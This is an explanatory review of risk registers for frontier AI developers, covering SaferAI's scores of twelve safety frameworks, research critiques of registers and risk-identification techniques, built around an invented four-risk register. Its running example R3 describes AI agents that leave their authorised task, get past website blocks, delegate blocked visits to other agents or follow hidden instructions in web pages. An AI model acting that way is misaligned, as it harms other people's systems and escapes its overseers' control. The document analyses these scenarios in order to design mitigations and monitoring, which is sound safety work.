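NVIDIA also scores hazards with a formula, likelihood × severity × observability. For the formula to work, hazards that are hard to notice must score high on observability, or the best-hidden ones would rank lowest. To stay informed, the company interviews its engineering teams about early warning signs and runs regular safety drills.

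Several parts of a good register are missing or unclear in NVIDIA's case. The SaferAI assessors found no apparent link between the formula and any scenario of how harm would occur. NVIDIA has teams with the authority to step in but does not specify their exact roles. Like the other eleven companies, it publishes no probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, so outsiders know that the repository exists but cannot judge its contents.

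### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed comparison of what the companies promise. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The assessors grouped the criteria under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, and weighted each group equally. Scores range from 0%, if a framework never mentions the practice, to 100%, if its treatment of the practice could hardly be better. One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

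Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. When the assessors combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion, the total was 54%, so most developers could improve a great deal by copying one another. But even the combined score is well short of the benchmark, and nobody knows whether a practice that suits one developer would work at another.

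Five of the criteria bear directly on registers.

| Practice | Best score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking risks | OpenAI and NVIDIA, 75% | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, 50% |
| Naming risk owners | Microsoft, 75% | NVIDIA and Anthropic, 50%; the other nine, 25% or less |
| Looking for unknown risks | 10% | Nine companies, 0% |
| Adding new risks to risk models | Meta, 75% | Ten companies, 10% or less |
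| Coordinating all risk management centrally | NVIDIA, 50% | All others, 25% or less |

The 75% score for risk tracking is less impressive than it looks. NVIDIA earned it for the repository, but OpenAI earned it for promising accurate tests of whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Such a test tracks one capability at a time and does not bring a company's risks together in one place. The assessors also could not tell how Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta combine their information.

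Ownership of risks is weak for a similar reason. Microsoft delegates authority over risks to particular senior executives. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but its policy leaves open whether this person owns the risks or only advises the people who do. In most of the other frameworks, it is hard to tell who is responsible for a given risk domain.

The most serious problem for the short-list view is that developers score lowest on risks that nobody has thought of yet. A list of three or four domains is safe only if somebody keeps checking whether others are missing. In its first framework, OpenAI dedicated a workstream to finding new categories and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive", but the later version scored almost nothing on this point. Meta has the best process for using what it finds, and is prepared to add new domains and design tests for them.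 However, the process starts only when a model can carry out a harmful scenario from beginning to end, and weaker versions of the same ability may already have hurt people by then.

The assessors read only the frameworks, so a company with an excellent internal register but a vague public document would score badly, while a company that breaks its promises could score well. For example, xAI committed to sharing test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The criteria also give credit for having a practice, regardless of its quality, so a developer could score well with thresholds that are far too high.

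The benchmark comes from the SaferAI proposal for a full register, and Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos worked on both the proposal and the assessment. A developer that favors short lists could reply that the assessors marked it down for not doing something it never thought wise. The assessors also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other groups rank the companies differently. SaferAI scored Meta and Google DeepMind almost level, at 21% and 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave them 5% and 20%.

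The low scores do support the narrower claim that the companies' public promises do not commit them to keeping a full, owned and regularly extended list of risks. Outsiders cannot learn from a safety framework whether the companies keep one anyway.

### What has changed since the assessment

Two companies revised their frameworks during the assessment, and the scores reflect the changes. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many of its commitments. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 made several thresholds less precise. For example, an earlier threshold for AI research mentioned a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while the new one refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress. Neither company clearly explained its changes, so it is hard to tell whether they were sensible corrections or retreats.

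Anthropic's score is out of date because the company issued version 3 of its policy in February 2026, which removed its promise to pause unilaterally. It also published a long explanation for the change. A unilateral pause is the strongest response a threshold can trigger, so removing the promise weakens the link between measuring a capability and acting on the result.

OpenAI's score does not cover the document it published in May 2026, and the company plans further changes to the Preparedness Framework itself. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It is now working on a framework to turn this into rules. Under such rules, a developer would have to justify each large training run before it went ahead, whether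 or not the model had crossed a threshold.

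## The case against relying on registers

Sceptics doubt that writing risks down does much to make an organisation safer. Their evidence comes from other industries, mostly from IT projects, so it can only suggest what might go wrong at an AI developer. There is also less of it than one would expect given how popular registers are. Donnelly, Clement and colleagues (2012) observed in *Redesigning risk frameworks and registers to support the assessment and communication* that researchers had done little work on what registers achieve inside firms. Much of the debate therefore relies on studies of risk management as a whole.

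The IEC text in Standards Malaysia, the standard that describes registers, lists five limitations of them and three strengths. One limitation is that registers look so easy to use that people may have "misplaced confidence in the information". The text also gives no reference documents for registers, though it gives two for risk matrices.

### The illusion of control

Drummond (2011), in *MIS and Illusions of Control*, argues that managers come to mistake the words in a risk register for the danger itself. Management information systems (MIS) are the reports and databases through which managers follow what is happening in an organisation. Many of them rely on metonymy, in which a part stands for the whole, as "the crown" stands for a monarchy. In a risk register, a few words and a rating stand for a complicated danger. Managers may review the entries as a ritual and come away with an illusion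 of control, even though diligent use of the register should, in theory, leave a company with almost no unpleasant surprises.

In the invented register of four risks, for example, the confidence field for the cyberattack (R1) records that the estimate is shaky. If an assistant shortened the register to one page for the board and left that field out, the directors would see a risk of 10% beside a limit of 10% and have no reason to ask anything further.

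The usual real example is Toyota, whose register listed the risk that malfunctions in the Prius, its hybrid car, would damage the company's reputation. Toyota failed to act. The case shows that a company can list a risk and still neglect it, but it doesn't show that the register caused the neglect, because a company without one might also have done nothing. The entry also described the malfunctions as a danger to Toyota's reputation, though they are primarily a danger to the people in the car. A manager who reads such an entry may work on publicity before having the fault fixed.

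*The Politics of Risk* (Drummond, 1996) is an earlier case study of Taurus, a failed £80 million IT project at the London Stock Exchange. It concludes that the balance of power between decision makers ultimately determines which risks an organisation accepts. Risk analysis can make matters worse if it reassures people enough to keep them investing in a failing project. In the invented register, Piet Janssen owns R1 and can suspend access to the model. Whether Janssen would do so in the week of a big launch depends on who could overrule the decision, and no field in the entry records that.

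A register can also protect managers better than it protects the public, because a manager whose project goes wrong can show that the register listed the risk. Murphy and Manson write in *Preparing for Failure*, a paper from the nuclear decommissioning industry, that in many organisations the register has become "a list of pre-prepared excuses". They also complain of meaningless descriptions, vague estimates and poor follow-through.

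Drummond's article appeared with several commentaries. Lyytinen (2011), in *MIS*, contrasts the urge to control with the control of illusions and works towards a dialectic between them. Liu (2011), in *Mirage Or Implementation Pitfalls*, defends registers as an effective tool and suggests that the problem may be how organisations implement them. That defence is hard to refute, since anyone can blame a failed register on poor implementation. But if most organisations implement registers poorly, a developer should expect to do the same unless it can say what it will do differently.

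In *The Risk of Risk Registers*, Budzier (2011) offers a more useful reply to Drummond, arguing that managing risk means managing discourse rather than tools. Budzier accepts that people confuse the register with reality, but says that a register used with common sense can get people from different departments to debate their risks and work together. This concedes a good deal to Drummond, because it places the value in the conversation rather than the finished table. An employee who fills in the register alone, however accurately, therefore misses most of the benefit.

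*Risk management the revealing hand* draws a similar lesson from seven case studies. It argues that risk management can reveal risks that managers would otherwise avoid thinking about, provided the organisation can overcome severe biases among its staff. It counts as a benefit that firms can then take on riskier projects. That may be good for a firm's shareholders, but it is a reason for caution at an AI developer, because if a register makes the leadership feel able to build a more dangerous model, some of the safety it provides is lost.

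### Known risks that managers ignore

People who rely on a register assume that once a risk is known, someone will deal with it. Kutsch and Hall (2010), in *Deliberate ignorance in project risk management*, tested this assumption by interviewing 18 people responsible for risk management in IT projects. Each interview covered a different project, with budgets ranging from £8,000 to about £1 billion. They chose projects whose managers had faced extreme difficulties because they expected to learn more from unusual cases than from typical ones. They started with three kinds of deliberate ignorance described in earlier research, and the interviews suggested a fourth, which they named suspension of belief.

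| Kind of ignorance | What happens | Projects, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Untopicality | Managers treat a risk as off-topic, often because it is hard to describe or fix | 7 |
| Undecidability | People cannot agree whether a risk is real or how serious it is | 6 |
| Taboo | People keep quiet about a risk because raising it would alarm a client or sponsor | 5 |
| Suspension of belief | Managers accept that a risk may be real but won't spend money on it until it happens | 6 |

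Fifteen of the 18 projects showed at least one of these. Because of how the researchers chose the projects, we can't infer from these numbers how common the problem is elsewhere. The interviews are more informative about how it arises.

Untopicality tends to skew registers towards simple technical risks. One manager explained that it is easy to write down that another lorry should be sent if the first fails to arrive, but much harder to put risks involving human behaviour into words. The manager admitted that the team had looked for risks that were easy to identify but "didn't actually have serious consequences for the project". An AI developer could make the same mistake by filling its register with server outages, which engineers know how to describe, and leaving out the chance that staff will come to trust a model too much.

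Disagreements often came from mistrust. One project involved several consultancies that competed with each other elsewhere, and the client suspected them all of hidden agendas. In another, the company whose name was on the product worried about its quality more than its partner did. People who build a model and people who test it for dangers could disagree for similar reasons.

Taboos began as early as the bidding stage. Managers who wanted to win a contract avoided mentioning risks because rival bidders would seem more confident. One did not want to be "the doomsayer" while everybody else was euphoric. Kutsch and Hall add that revealing a risk can, in an extreme case, get a project cancelled. Under frameworks with capability thresholds, if reporting a dangerous ability could halt a model's development, the people who find it have a stronger reason to keep quiet or to describe it in milder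 terms.

Managers who suspended belief regarded future risks as a kind of fiction and preferred to spend their time on facts. The cost of preventing a problem is visible at once, while the problem may never occur. Sometimes waiting is sensible, as with the lorry. In the invented register, the developer could correct much of the harmful medical advice (R4) after the first complaints. But if somebody steals the model's weights (R2), the developer cannot get every copy back. Marking each entry to show whether the developer could still put things right afterwards would help managers avoid waiting when they can't.

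Three of the 18 projects had no formal risk management, and in some of the others it had become a formality. One interviewee described people who believed they were managing risk as long as a register existed somewhere and they paid lip service to it fairly often.

These are managers' own accounts of their projects, and their clients or sponsors might have described them differently. Kutsch and Hall also warn against generalising beyond IT projects, and suggest that an organisation's culture matters more than a project's size or complexity. It is therefore reasonable to look for the same pressures in an AI developer's culture, and a company racing to release a model before its rivals faces some of them.

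The researchers advise agreeing on the scope of the exercise, building enough trust for people to agree on which risks are real, and then setting priorities and sticking to them. A register can help with part of this. For example, the if-then rules that SaferAI proposes are a good answer to suspension of belief, because the company decides what it will do before the risk feels real and before acting becomes expensive. But no rule can help with a taboo risk, because nobody enters it in the register.

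### Evidence on whether risk management works

If risk management were mostly ritual, projects that practised it would do no better than projects that did not. *Does risk management contribute to IT project success?* (de Bakker, Boonstra and Wortmann, 2010) reviewed the evidence in a meta-analysis and examined whether the assumptions behind risk management hold. An earlier conference paper, *Risk management does (not) contribute to project success* (de Bakker, 2009), reviewed ten years of publications and found that the evidence was "still anecdotal" and mostly reflected how people assume risk management works, not how they use it. Standard methods assume that managers decide rationally and carry out every step in the right order, but studies of real projects have found that they often do neither. Some researchers did report benefits, such as more timely delivery and better estimates of the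 resources a task would need.

De Bakker then looked closely at one successful project, in which a large food company based in the Netherlands installed new business software in a little over a year, on time and close to budget. The project manager, two consultants and a senior user all called it a success, although some functions had got worse and, in one case, staff had to go back to using a fax machine. Everybody except the user thought risk management had influenced the result. They gave most credit to risk allocation, making a particular person responsible for each risk, because it pushed people to act.

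Risk registration, or writing the risks down, was one of the seven practices in the study, but the interviewees did not credit it. This is weak evidence against registers, because it comes from four people on one project, with no comparison project, and a company can hardly allocate risks without some record of them. Still, it suggests that a developer short of time should work on the owner field before the format of the table. The interviewees also thought that the project had made too little use of risk reporting, and that as a result only a small group took responsibility for the risks. That supports the SaferAI proposal to let every employee read the register.

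The best evidence in favour of risk management comes from an experiment with 53 project groups. *The communicative effect of risk identification on project success* (de Bakker, Boonstra and Wortmann, 2014) tested a single activity, identifying risks, and found that it improved both the groups' measured success and their own opinion of how well they had done. Communication between members played a crucial role. De Bakker's dissertation, *Dialogue on risk effects of project risk management on project success*, which includes a similar experiment, also found that discussing risks as a group raised the quality of the result and how highly people valued it.

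These findings fit Budzier's reply to Drummond. They also fit the IEC text, which lists as one strength of registers that building one usually involves many people and makes them more aware of risk. In practice, this means that the people who test the model's hacking skills and the people who run its filters should meet to write the entry for R1. If a coordinator collects the same information by email, the table may look identical, but the two groups will have learned less from each other.

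None of this shows that talking about risks prevents rare disasters. A project group can finish its work in weeks and compare its results with other groups' results, but a developer can't measure its safety against catastrophe that way. In the invented register, the chance of somebody stealing the weights is 2% a year, or one theft in 50 years on average. Even if a better register halved that chance, a few years without a theft would be likely with either register, so the developer couldn't tell from its own record whether the better one had helped.

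There is also direct evidence that organisations overlook many problems. *Managing risks in complex projects* reports on a four-year field study of 35 large projects at 17 high-technology companies. Almost half of the contingencies that arose went undetected until they had affected a project's performance. The study also found that some of the most successful projects dealt with risks early, which is a reason to look harder for them.

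### Accidents that no single row describes

Some dangers are hard to record even when people are honest and attentive. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, argues that many accidents come from interactions between parts that all work as intended. A standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. When the craft unfolded its legs during descent, sensors in the legs probably produced a brief signal that the software registered as a landing. The software then shut off the engines in mid-air. Neither the sensors nor the engines had failed, and the software had followed its specification, so a list with rows for "sensor failure" and "engine failure" would have missed the danger.

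The IEC text in Standards Malaysia acknowledges that registers are typically based on events, which makes some forms of risk difficult to describe accurately. When risk builds up gradually through a series of small compromises, as it did at NASA before the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, there may be no single event to record until the accident.

The simplest case of the problem involves two linked events. In the invented register, the chance of a major cyberattack (R1) is 10% a year and the chance of a theft of the weights (R2) is 2%. A reader who treats the two as independent would calculate the chance of both in the same year as 10% × 2% = 0.2%, or 1 in 500. But thieves can run the model without its safeguards, and the entry for R1 gives a 40% chance of an attack without safeguards. If that figure also applies after a theft, the chance of a theft followed by an attack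 is 2% × 40% = 0.8%, or 1 in 125, which is four times the estimate that assumes independence.

A note about the link between R1 and R2 deals with that case. Leveson's objection goes further, because the parts of an accident may not look like risks. For example, the developer might train its agents to try another route when something blocks their work. The network team might give approved tools access to the internet so that engineers don't have to ask each time, and the monitoring team might turn off alerts for approved tools because most of them are false alarms. Each decision would be reasonable, but together they would allow an agent to reach other people's systems without anybody noticing, which is the event in R3. The entry for R3 might list the network rules and the monitoring as mitigations, and an inspector who checked them separately would find both working.

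Defenders of registers can reply that this is a problem with the analysis behind the register. Leveson's own method, system-theoretic process analysis, looks for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system, and a developer could enter its results in the register. For risks too complex for a single row, the IEC text suggests a bow tie diagram, which can show several sources, several outcomes and the controls that might fail. The reply is fair, but it reduces the register to an index of the analyses and diagrams that explain the danger, and a manager who reads only the table will not understand it.

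Recording risks in separate rows can also make it difficult to combine the information into an overall treatment programme, according to the IEC text. Suppose the developer considers letting fewer staff reach the servers that hold the weights. The owner of R2 would count the thefts this prevents, but might not count the cyberattacks that would have followed them, because Janssen owns that risk. The measure could look too expensive to R2's owner and irrelevant to Janssen, yet be worth the money to the company as a whole.

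## How risks get onto the list

Supporters and critics of registers also disagree about whether a list of risks can be complete enough to rely on. People who want one full register think a developer can get close to a complete list by starting from published lists and then searching methodically for what they leave out. A short list can omit most risks, but it must include the catastrophic ones. Sceptics doubt that either kind of list will be good enough, because people tend to write down the risks that are easy to describe. The IEC text in Standards Malaysia calls for a methodical search, but it also calls for a way to capture new risks later, since an assessment will sometimes miss one.

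How much people find when they search for risks depends on the techniques they use. R3 in the invented register, the agent that acts outside its authorised task on other people's systems, is a good test case because its causes may lie in the model, the software around it or the people who supervise it. The details added to R3 below are also invented.

### Which techniques suit AI developers

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews risk assessment techniques for companies that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Koessler and Schuett started from IEC 31010 and looked for further techniques in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They collected more than 100 in total, although IEC 31010 already contained most of the popular ones.

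Koessler and Schuett were interested in catastrophes, such as several million deaths, so they excluded techniques that apply only to business risks and those that neglect unlikely but extreme events. They also excluded techniques for ensuring that people perform routine tasks reliably, and many that engineers had developed to assess hardware. From the rest they chose ten, preferring techniques that can handle complex interactions, combine the views of people with different knowledge and clarify how the future might unfold.

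| Technique | Purpose | Step | Strength of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typologies and taxonomies | Sorting risks into categories | Identification | Strongly recommended |
| Scenario analysis | Exploring possible futures for the risks they contain | Identification | Recommended |
| Fishbone method | Tracing an event back to its causes | Identification | Recommended |
| Causal mapping | Drawing how events influence one another | Analysis | Recommended |
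| Delphi technique | Collecting expert estimates over several rounds | Analysis | Strongly recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Estimating how one event changes the chance of another | Analysis | Encouraged |
| Bow tie analysis | Checking the controls before and after an event | Analysis | Recommended |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Finding out how a system of controls could become unsafe | Analysis | Encouraged |
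| Checklists | Asking standard questions before frequent decisions | Evaluation | Encouraged |
| Risk matrices | Rating risks by likelihood and consequence | Evaluation | Strongly recommended |

IEC 31010 lists all ten techniques except STPA. The reviewers based the strength of each recommendation on their own judgement and did not test the techniques on an AI company. They also stress that all ten together would not be enough, and that developers need AI-specific tests, such as tests for dangerous capabilities.

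One of the exclusions now looks doubtful. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett left out techniques for human reliability because they saw no routine task at an AGI company that could lead to a catastrophe if an employee did it badly. They added that developers should reconsider these techniques if employees began to oversee dangerous AI systems. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its models during training. Wherever people review the alerts from such monitoring, a tired reviewer is a source of risk. IEC 31010 already includes a suitable technique, human reliability analysis.

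The ten also leave out the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a workshop in which a facilitator asks questions that begin with "what if" or "how could". According to the IEC text, it needs little preparation from the team and produces a risk register with little extra effort. A small developer with no register could reasonably start there, though the text warns that the workshop may miss complex or linked causes.

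### Taxonomies and the MIT AI Risk Repository

A taxonomy sorts risks into categories, ideally with no overlaps or gaps. (Strictly, a taxonomy is based on data and a typology on concepts, but people often use "taxonomy" for both.) Combining the categories can reveal new risks. Koessler and Schuett start with a typology of global catastrophes that mentions AI only in connection with weapons. They combine its categories for food supplies and errors of human judgement to identify a different risk, that people who trust machines too much could let food supplies depend entirely on AI, and that those supplies could then break down.

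A developer can start its taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks that other people have described. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues compiled it for *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) by searching academic databases for documents that classify AI risks and selecting among them by rules fixed in advance. They also asked the people who wrote those documents to suggest others, and checked both the works the documents cited and the works that cited them. From the first 43 documents, they copied out each risk with a quotation and a page number.

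"The AI Risk Repository" sorts risks using best-fit framework synthesis, which involves choosing an existing classification that seems suitable, trying to place every risk in it, and changing the categories when something does not fit. This produced two classifications. The first covers causes: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The second has seven domains, such as misinformation and privacy, divided into 24 subdomains.

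The March 2026 version of *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. The number of distinct risks is smaller, because different sources often describe the same concern in different words. The database can't serve as a company's register, because who should own each risk and how likely it is depend on the company.

The repository provides some of the best evidence that individual lists are incomplete. When it covered 65 documents, the most complete one mentioned 19 of the 24 subdomains and the average was 8, so a developer relying on a typical published list would have missed two thirds of them. Some gaps are especially relevant to frontier developers. Only 5% of the documents discussed risks from several AI systems interacting, and only 13% of the risks were described as arising before deployment.

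The MIT AI Risk Repository also keeps growing. Its *Repository Update* (2025) lists about 770 categories of risk in August 2024 and more than 1,700 by December 2025. Part of the growth comes from adding older documents, such as a UK government paper from 2023, so the number of known dangers has not necessarily doubled. The most recent nine frameworks added about 200 categories but no new subdomain. A developer can therefore be more confident about the broad headings than about what belongs under them. This is only limited reassurance, because a heading like "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" could cover almost anything.

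R3 could go under at least three of the headings defined in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* If the agent ignores its limits to finish a job, the risk falls under AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. If it misunderstands its limits, the problem is a lack of capability or robustness. If it exceeds its limits because of what other agents do, it is a multi-agent risk. Each heading suggests a different cause, so classifying R3 helps to fill in the entry's source field, but it does not show how the event would unfold at this particular company. The IEC text also warns that checklists and taxonomies cover only what somebody already knows or has imagined, and that fixed categories can steer people away from important aspects of a risk.

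Campos and colleagues recommend the repository as a starting point. They also require scientific agreement and a written reason for every exclusion. Applying this rule to all 1,725 risks would be tedious, but a developer could begin with the 24 subdomains and make sure that each has either an entry or a written reason for having none. A company whose only model transcribes speech could easily explain why it has no entry for weapons design. Cohere excludes nuclear risks and self-replication on the grounds that the research is immature. That would not meet the rule, because immature research is a sign that scientists have yet to agree.

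### Working forwards and backwards

Scenario analysis works forwards from the present. A group chooses an issue and a few forces that will shape it, combines the forces into several possible futures, and writes a short story about how each future might come about. The group then discusses the risks in each future. For R3, the forces might be how closely people supervise agents and how websites treat those agents.

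| | Most websites admit agents | Most websites block agents |
|---|---|---|
| **People approve each step** | Bored users approve steps without reading them | Users approve a way around a block without knowing whose rule they are breaking |
| **People see only the result** | Small mistakes spread across many sites before anybody notices | Agents that have learned to persist look for ways past the blocks |

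The bottom right scenario looks the most dangerous of the four, because agents there have a reason to break in and nobody is watching them. The exercise helps the developer fill in the consequence field and suggests key risk indicators. The developer could track how many websites block agents and how many tasks run without human approval. If both numbers rise, the world is moving towards that scenario.

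Scenario analysis cannot supply a probability, and according to the IEC text there is little evidence that the long-term futures people explore will occur. The results also depend heavily on which forces the group chooses, and the technique provides no guidance on that choice. A group that chose the price of computer chips and the number of competitors might never have thought of R3.

The fishbone method works backwards from an event to its causes. The group writes the event at the head of a diagram and draws a bone for each broad category of cause, such as the model, the instructions, the tools, the staff and the oversight. For each bone, the group keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. Under oversight, the group might conclude that nobody stopped the agent because the alerts for approved tools were off. They were off because most of them were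 false alarms, and this was because the software flagged every website that an agent had not visited before, which an engineer can fix.

Koessler and Schuett suggest looking in particular for moments when nobody is checking what a model is doing, such as a change of shift. They also describe a version of the fishbone diagram whose bones follow the steps of development in order, from the first training run to monitoring after release. This could help a developer notice that risk R3 can occur during a test as well as when a customer is using the model.

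The fishbone method is quick and fills in the source field more thoroughly than a taxonomy does. Its main weakness is that it separates causes into categories at the start, so people may overlook how causes in different categories combine. In the accident described earlier, three teams made decisions that were dangerous only together. A fishbone diagram could place each decision on a separate bone, and people could still miss the danger.

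### Examining the controls

Bow tie analysis and STPA help a developer judge whether its mitigations would work. A bow tie diagram has the event at its centre, the causes on the left and the consequences on the right. The group draws each control as a bar across the path it is meant to block. It then adds anything that could make a control fail, and the routine work, such as training or inspection, that keeps the control working.

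For R3, one cause on the left might be a web page with hidden instructions that mislead the agent, and the control could be a filter on the text the agent reads. Another cause might be an agent that tries to get around a restriction, which network rules could block. The consequences on the right include damaged records and a long investigation. An automatic stop could limit the damage, and a log of everything the agent touched would shorten the investigation. The group might also note that frequent false alarms could lead staff to ignore alerts. One remedy would be to send an agent out of bounds on purpose each week, in a closed test environment, and check that somebody responds.

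The diagram shows what to enter in the field for current mitigations, and any path without a bar belongs in the action plan. The share of deliberate violations that staff catch in the weekly test would also serve as a key control indicator.

However, a bow tie can make a set of controls look stronger than it is. Suppose the network rules fail to stop one attempt in ten and the alerts miss one attempt in ten. If the failures are independent, 1/10 × 1/10, or one attempt in 100, gets past both. But if both controls rely on the same list of approved tools, an agent that misuses an approved tool may get past both, and one attempt in ten could then get through. The diagram shows two bars in both cases. The IEC text therefore limits calculations on a bow tie to cases where the paths are independent, and notes that they often are not.

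STPA is designed for problems of this kind. The analysts first define the system, limiting it to parts the developer has some control over, such as the agents, their tools, the network rules and the monitoring staff. They then list the losses to prevent, in this case damage to other people's systems. Next, they list the hazardous states that could lead to a loss, such as an agent being able to change a system its task does not mention. They also list the constraints that would rule out those states.

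Next, the analysts draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, what actions they take and what feedback they get. In R3, the monitoring team controls the agents by stopping them, and relies on alerts to know when to do so. The analysts then consider four ways each control action could be unsafe.

| Problem with the action | Example for "stop the agent" |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | An agent leaves its task and carries on |
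| Somebody takes it when it is unsafe | The team stops an agent halfway through changing a customer database, which leaves the records corrupted |
| It comes at the wrong time | The stop arrives after the agent has deleted the files |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The agent restarts an hour later and resumes the same task |

On a bow tie, stopping the agent would appear only as a safeguard. The second row shows that it can also cause the damage.

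Finally, the analysts look for reasons each unsafe action might happen. For example, the monitoring team might fail to stop an agent because the team believes approved tools cannot reach the internet, which was true until the network team changed the rules. The monitoring team is relying on outdated information, even though nothing has broken. The remedy is a new constraint that no tool gains internet access until the monitoring team agrees. STPA therefore contributes to the mitigations and the action plan. It also contributes to the field for linked risks, because the same network rules may matter to several entries.

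STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, and it doesn't estimate likelihood, so a developer needs another method for that, such as a Delphi survey. Its inventors claim that it finds more causes than other techniques, but Koessler and Schuett report that this is contested and that it may just find different ones. They recommend starting with a bow tie and using STPA for complex problems. R3 would qualify because many of its causes involve several teams.

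### Searching for risks that no list contains

All of these techniques depend on what the people using them can imagine. One way to check their work is red teaming, in which people examine a problem as an adversary would. AI developers often give their red teams a particular danger to test for, but in *open-ended* red teaming, the testers explore the model without keeping to preset categories.

Campos and colleagues give the example of models that accept very long inputs. A developer might have assumed that a model could help with biological weapons only if it had learned the relevant biology during training. Once users can supply large amounts of text, the model may become helpful by drawing on what they provide. Repeating the tests from the original assessment would not reveal this, and the developer has to revise the assessment.

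To look for surprises related to R3, testers could give agents ordinary jobs with unusual obstacles. They might find that an agent without access to a website asks another agent to visit it instead. Campos and colleagues suggest sorting such findings in stages, so that only those that still look serious get a full analysis. A fishbone diagram is useful early on, when the testers know what happened but not why. If the finding holds up, it leads to a new entry or changes an existing one.

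The testers need expertise, time and enough access to the model. Campos and colleagues want some of them to come from outside the company, and want developers to promise not to interfere with or suppress outsiders' findings. Using outside testers partly addresses the problem of taboo risks, because they have less to lose than employees by reporting something that could delay a release. SaferAI found that few developers commit to such a search.

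A red team can show that a risk exists, but even a very good one cannot show that none remain. Ziosi and colleagues identify five open problems in risk identification. Developers could most easily act now on the one about how people use a model and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. Safety frameworks mostly cover a model's capabilities and its propensities, such as a tendency to undermine safeguards, and cover its tools and permissions less systematically. Ziosi and colleagues class this gap as a shortcoming in implementation, so developers can address it without a scientific breakthrough. The gap is serious for R3, because a mediocre agent with a company's passwords could do more damage than a highly capable one with no access.

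The other four problems are harder. Existing techniques capture complex interactions and unknown risks poorly. Nobody has a systematic way to identify events without historical precedent. It is unclear how to judge mitigations that have hardly been used in real conditions. Developers often assess a model early, but many harms emerge only after other companies have built it into their products.

Records of past incidents are of limited help. The AI Incident Database alone holds more than 3,000 cases of harm or near harm, according to Slattery and colleagues. But many such databases rely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that they may contain the events that received the most attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. Incidents of R3 would be easy to undercount because a website's owner may never learn that an AI agent caused the trouble.

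A developer therefore can't prove that its list is complete, but it can show how thoroughly it looked. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a register state the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used and how the list has changed over time. The note for R3 might read: "Fishbone and bow tie done in October 2026. STPA not yet done. Agents run by other companies not covered." A reader could then see where risks are most likely to be missing. Developers with short lists have even more reason to keep such a record, because a reader can't tell from a list of three domains whether the developer considered a fourth and rejected it or never thought of it.

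### How large an entry should be

Splitting a risk into several entries makes each one look smaller, as in the earlier example of cyberattacks on ten industries. It can also change the order in which a developer ranks its risks.

Suppose the developer in the invented register ranks its risks by multiplying the chance per year by the loss. The cyberattack (R1) comes first, with 10% × $500 million = $50 million a year. Medical advice (R4) follows with $42 million, then theft of the weights (R2) with $40 million and stray agents (R3) with $7.2 million. Now an analyst splits R1 into five equally likely entries, for attacks on banks, hospitals, shops, factories and power companies. Each has a chance of about 2% and comes to $10 million a year. The cyberattack drops from first place to a five-way tie for third, although the danger hasn't changed. An owner who wanted less scrutiny could therefore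 lower a risk's rank by splitting it into more detailed entries.

Merging risks, by contrast, can hide differences in their likelihood and severity. R3 covers both an agent that fills in a stranger's contact form with nonsense and one that deletes a company's customer records. The 90% chance may come almost entirely from the first kind of incident and the $8 million mostly from the second, but someone reading the two figures together would conclude that an expensive accident is nearly certain. The incidents also need different mitigations. Limiting how many forms an agent can submit would prevent much of the nuisance, but protecting the records would require tighter permissions.

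Koessler and Schuett advise keeping the level of detail as consistent as possible across the register. When a catastrophe is too hard to rate, they suggest rating its sources. For example, instead of rating a terrorist attack with a new pathogen, a developer could rate each way that users might get past its safeguards. This makes rating easier, but it ranks failures of controls alongside the harms those controls are meant to prevent, and the IEC text is intended to keep the two separate.

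A hierarchy avoids most of these problems. The IEC text recommends that taxonomies have several levels, and a developer can arrange a register the same way. The developer would rank R3 as a single entry and list the nuisance incidents and the deleted records beneath it, each with its own likelihood, loss and mitigations. Splitting an entry further would then give the people working on it more detail without changing its place in the ranking.

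## Ranking risks with a matrix

Once a developer has written its entries at a consistent level of detail, it must decide which risks deserve attention first. Many organisations use a risk matrix for this. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend that AI companies do the same, but *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) concluded that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than chance. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the matrix for different purposes.

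### Building the matrix

According to the IEC text in Standards Malaysia, an organisation first defines a scale for consequence and another for likelihood, usually with three to five points each. It then draws a grid with one scale along each axis and gives every cell a priority, typically marked with a colour. It can also attach a rule to each priority, such as which level of management must handle the risk.

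To rate a risk, people pick the consequence that fits it best and then judge the likelihood of that consequence, which can be much lower than the likelihood of the event. In the restaurant with the deep fryer, the chance of a fire is 1 in 100 a year, but the chance of losing the building is 1 in 1,000. Anyone who picks losing the building as the consequence has to use 1 in 1,000 as the likelihood.

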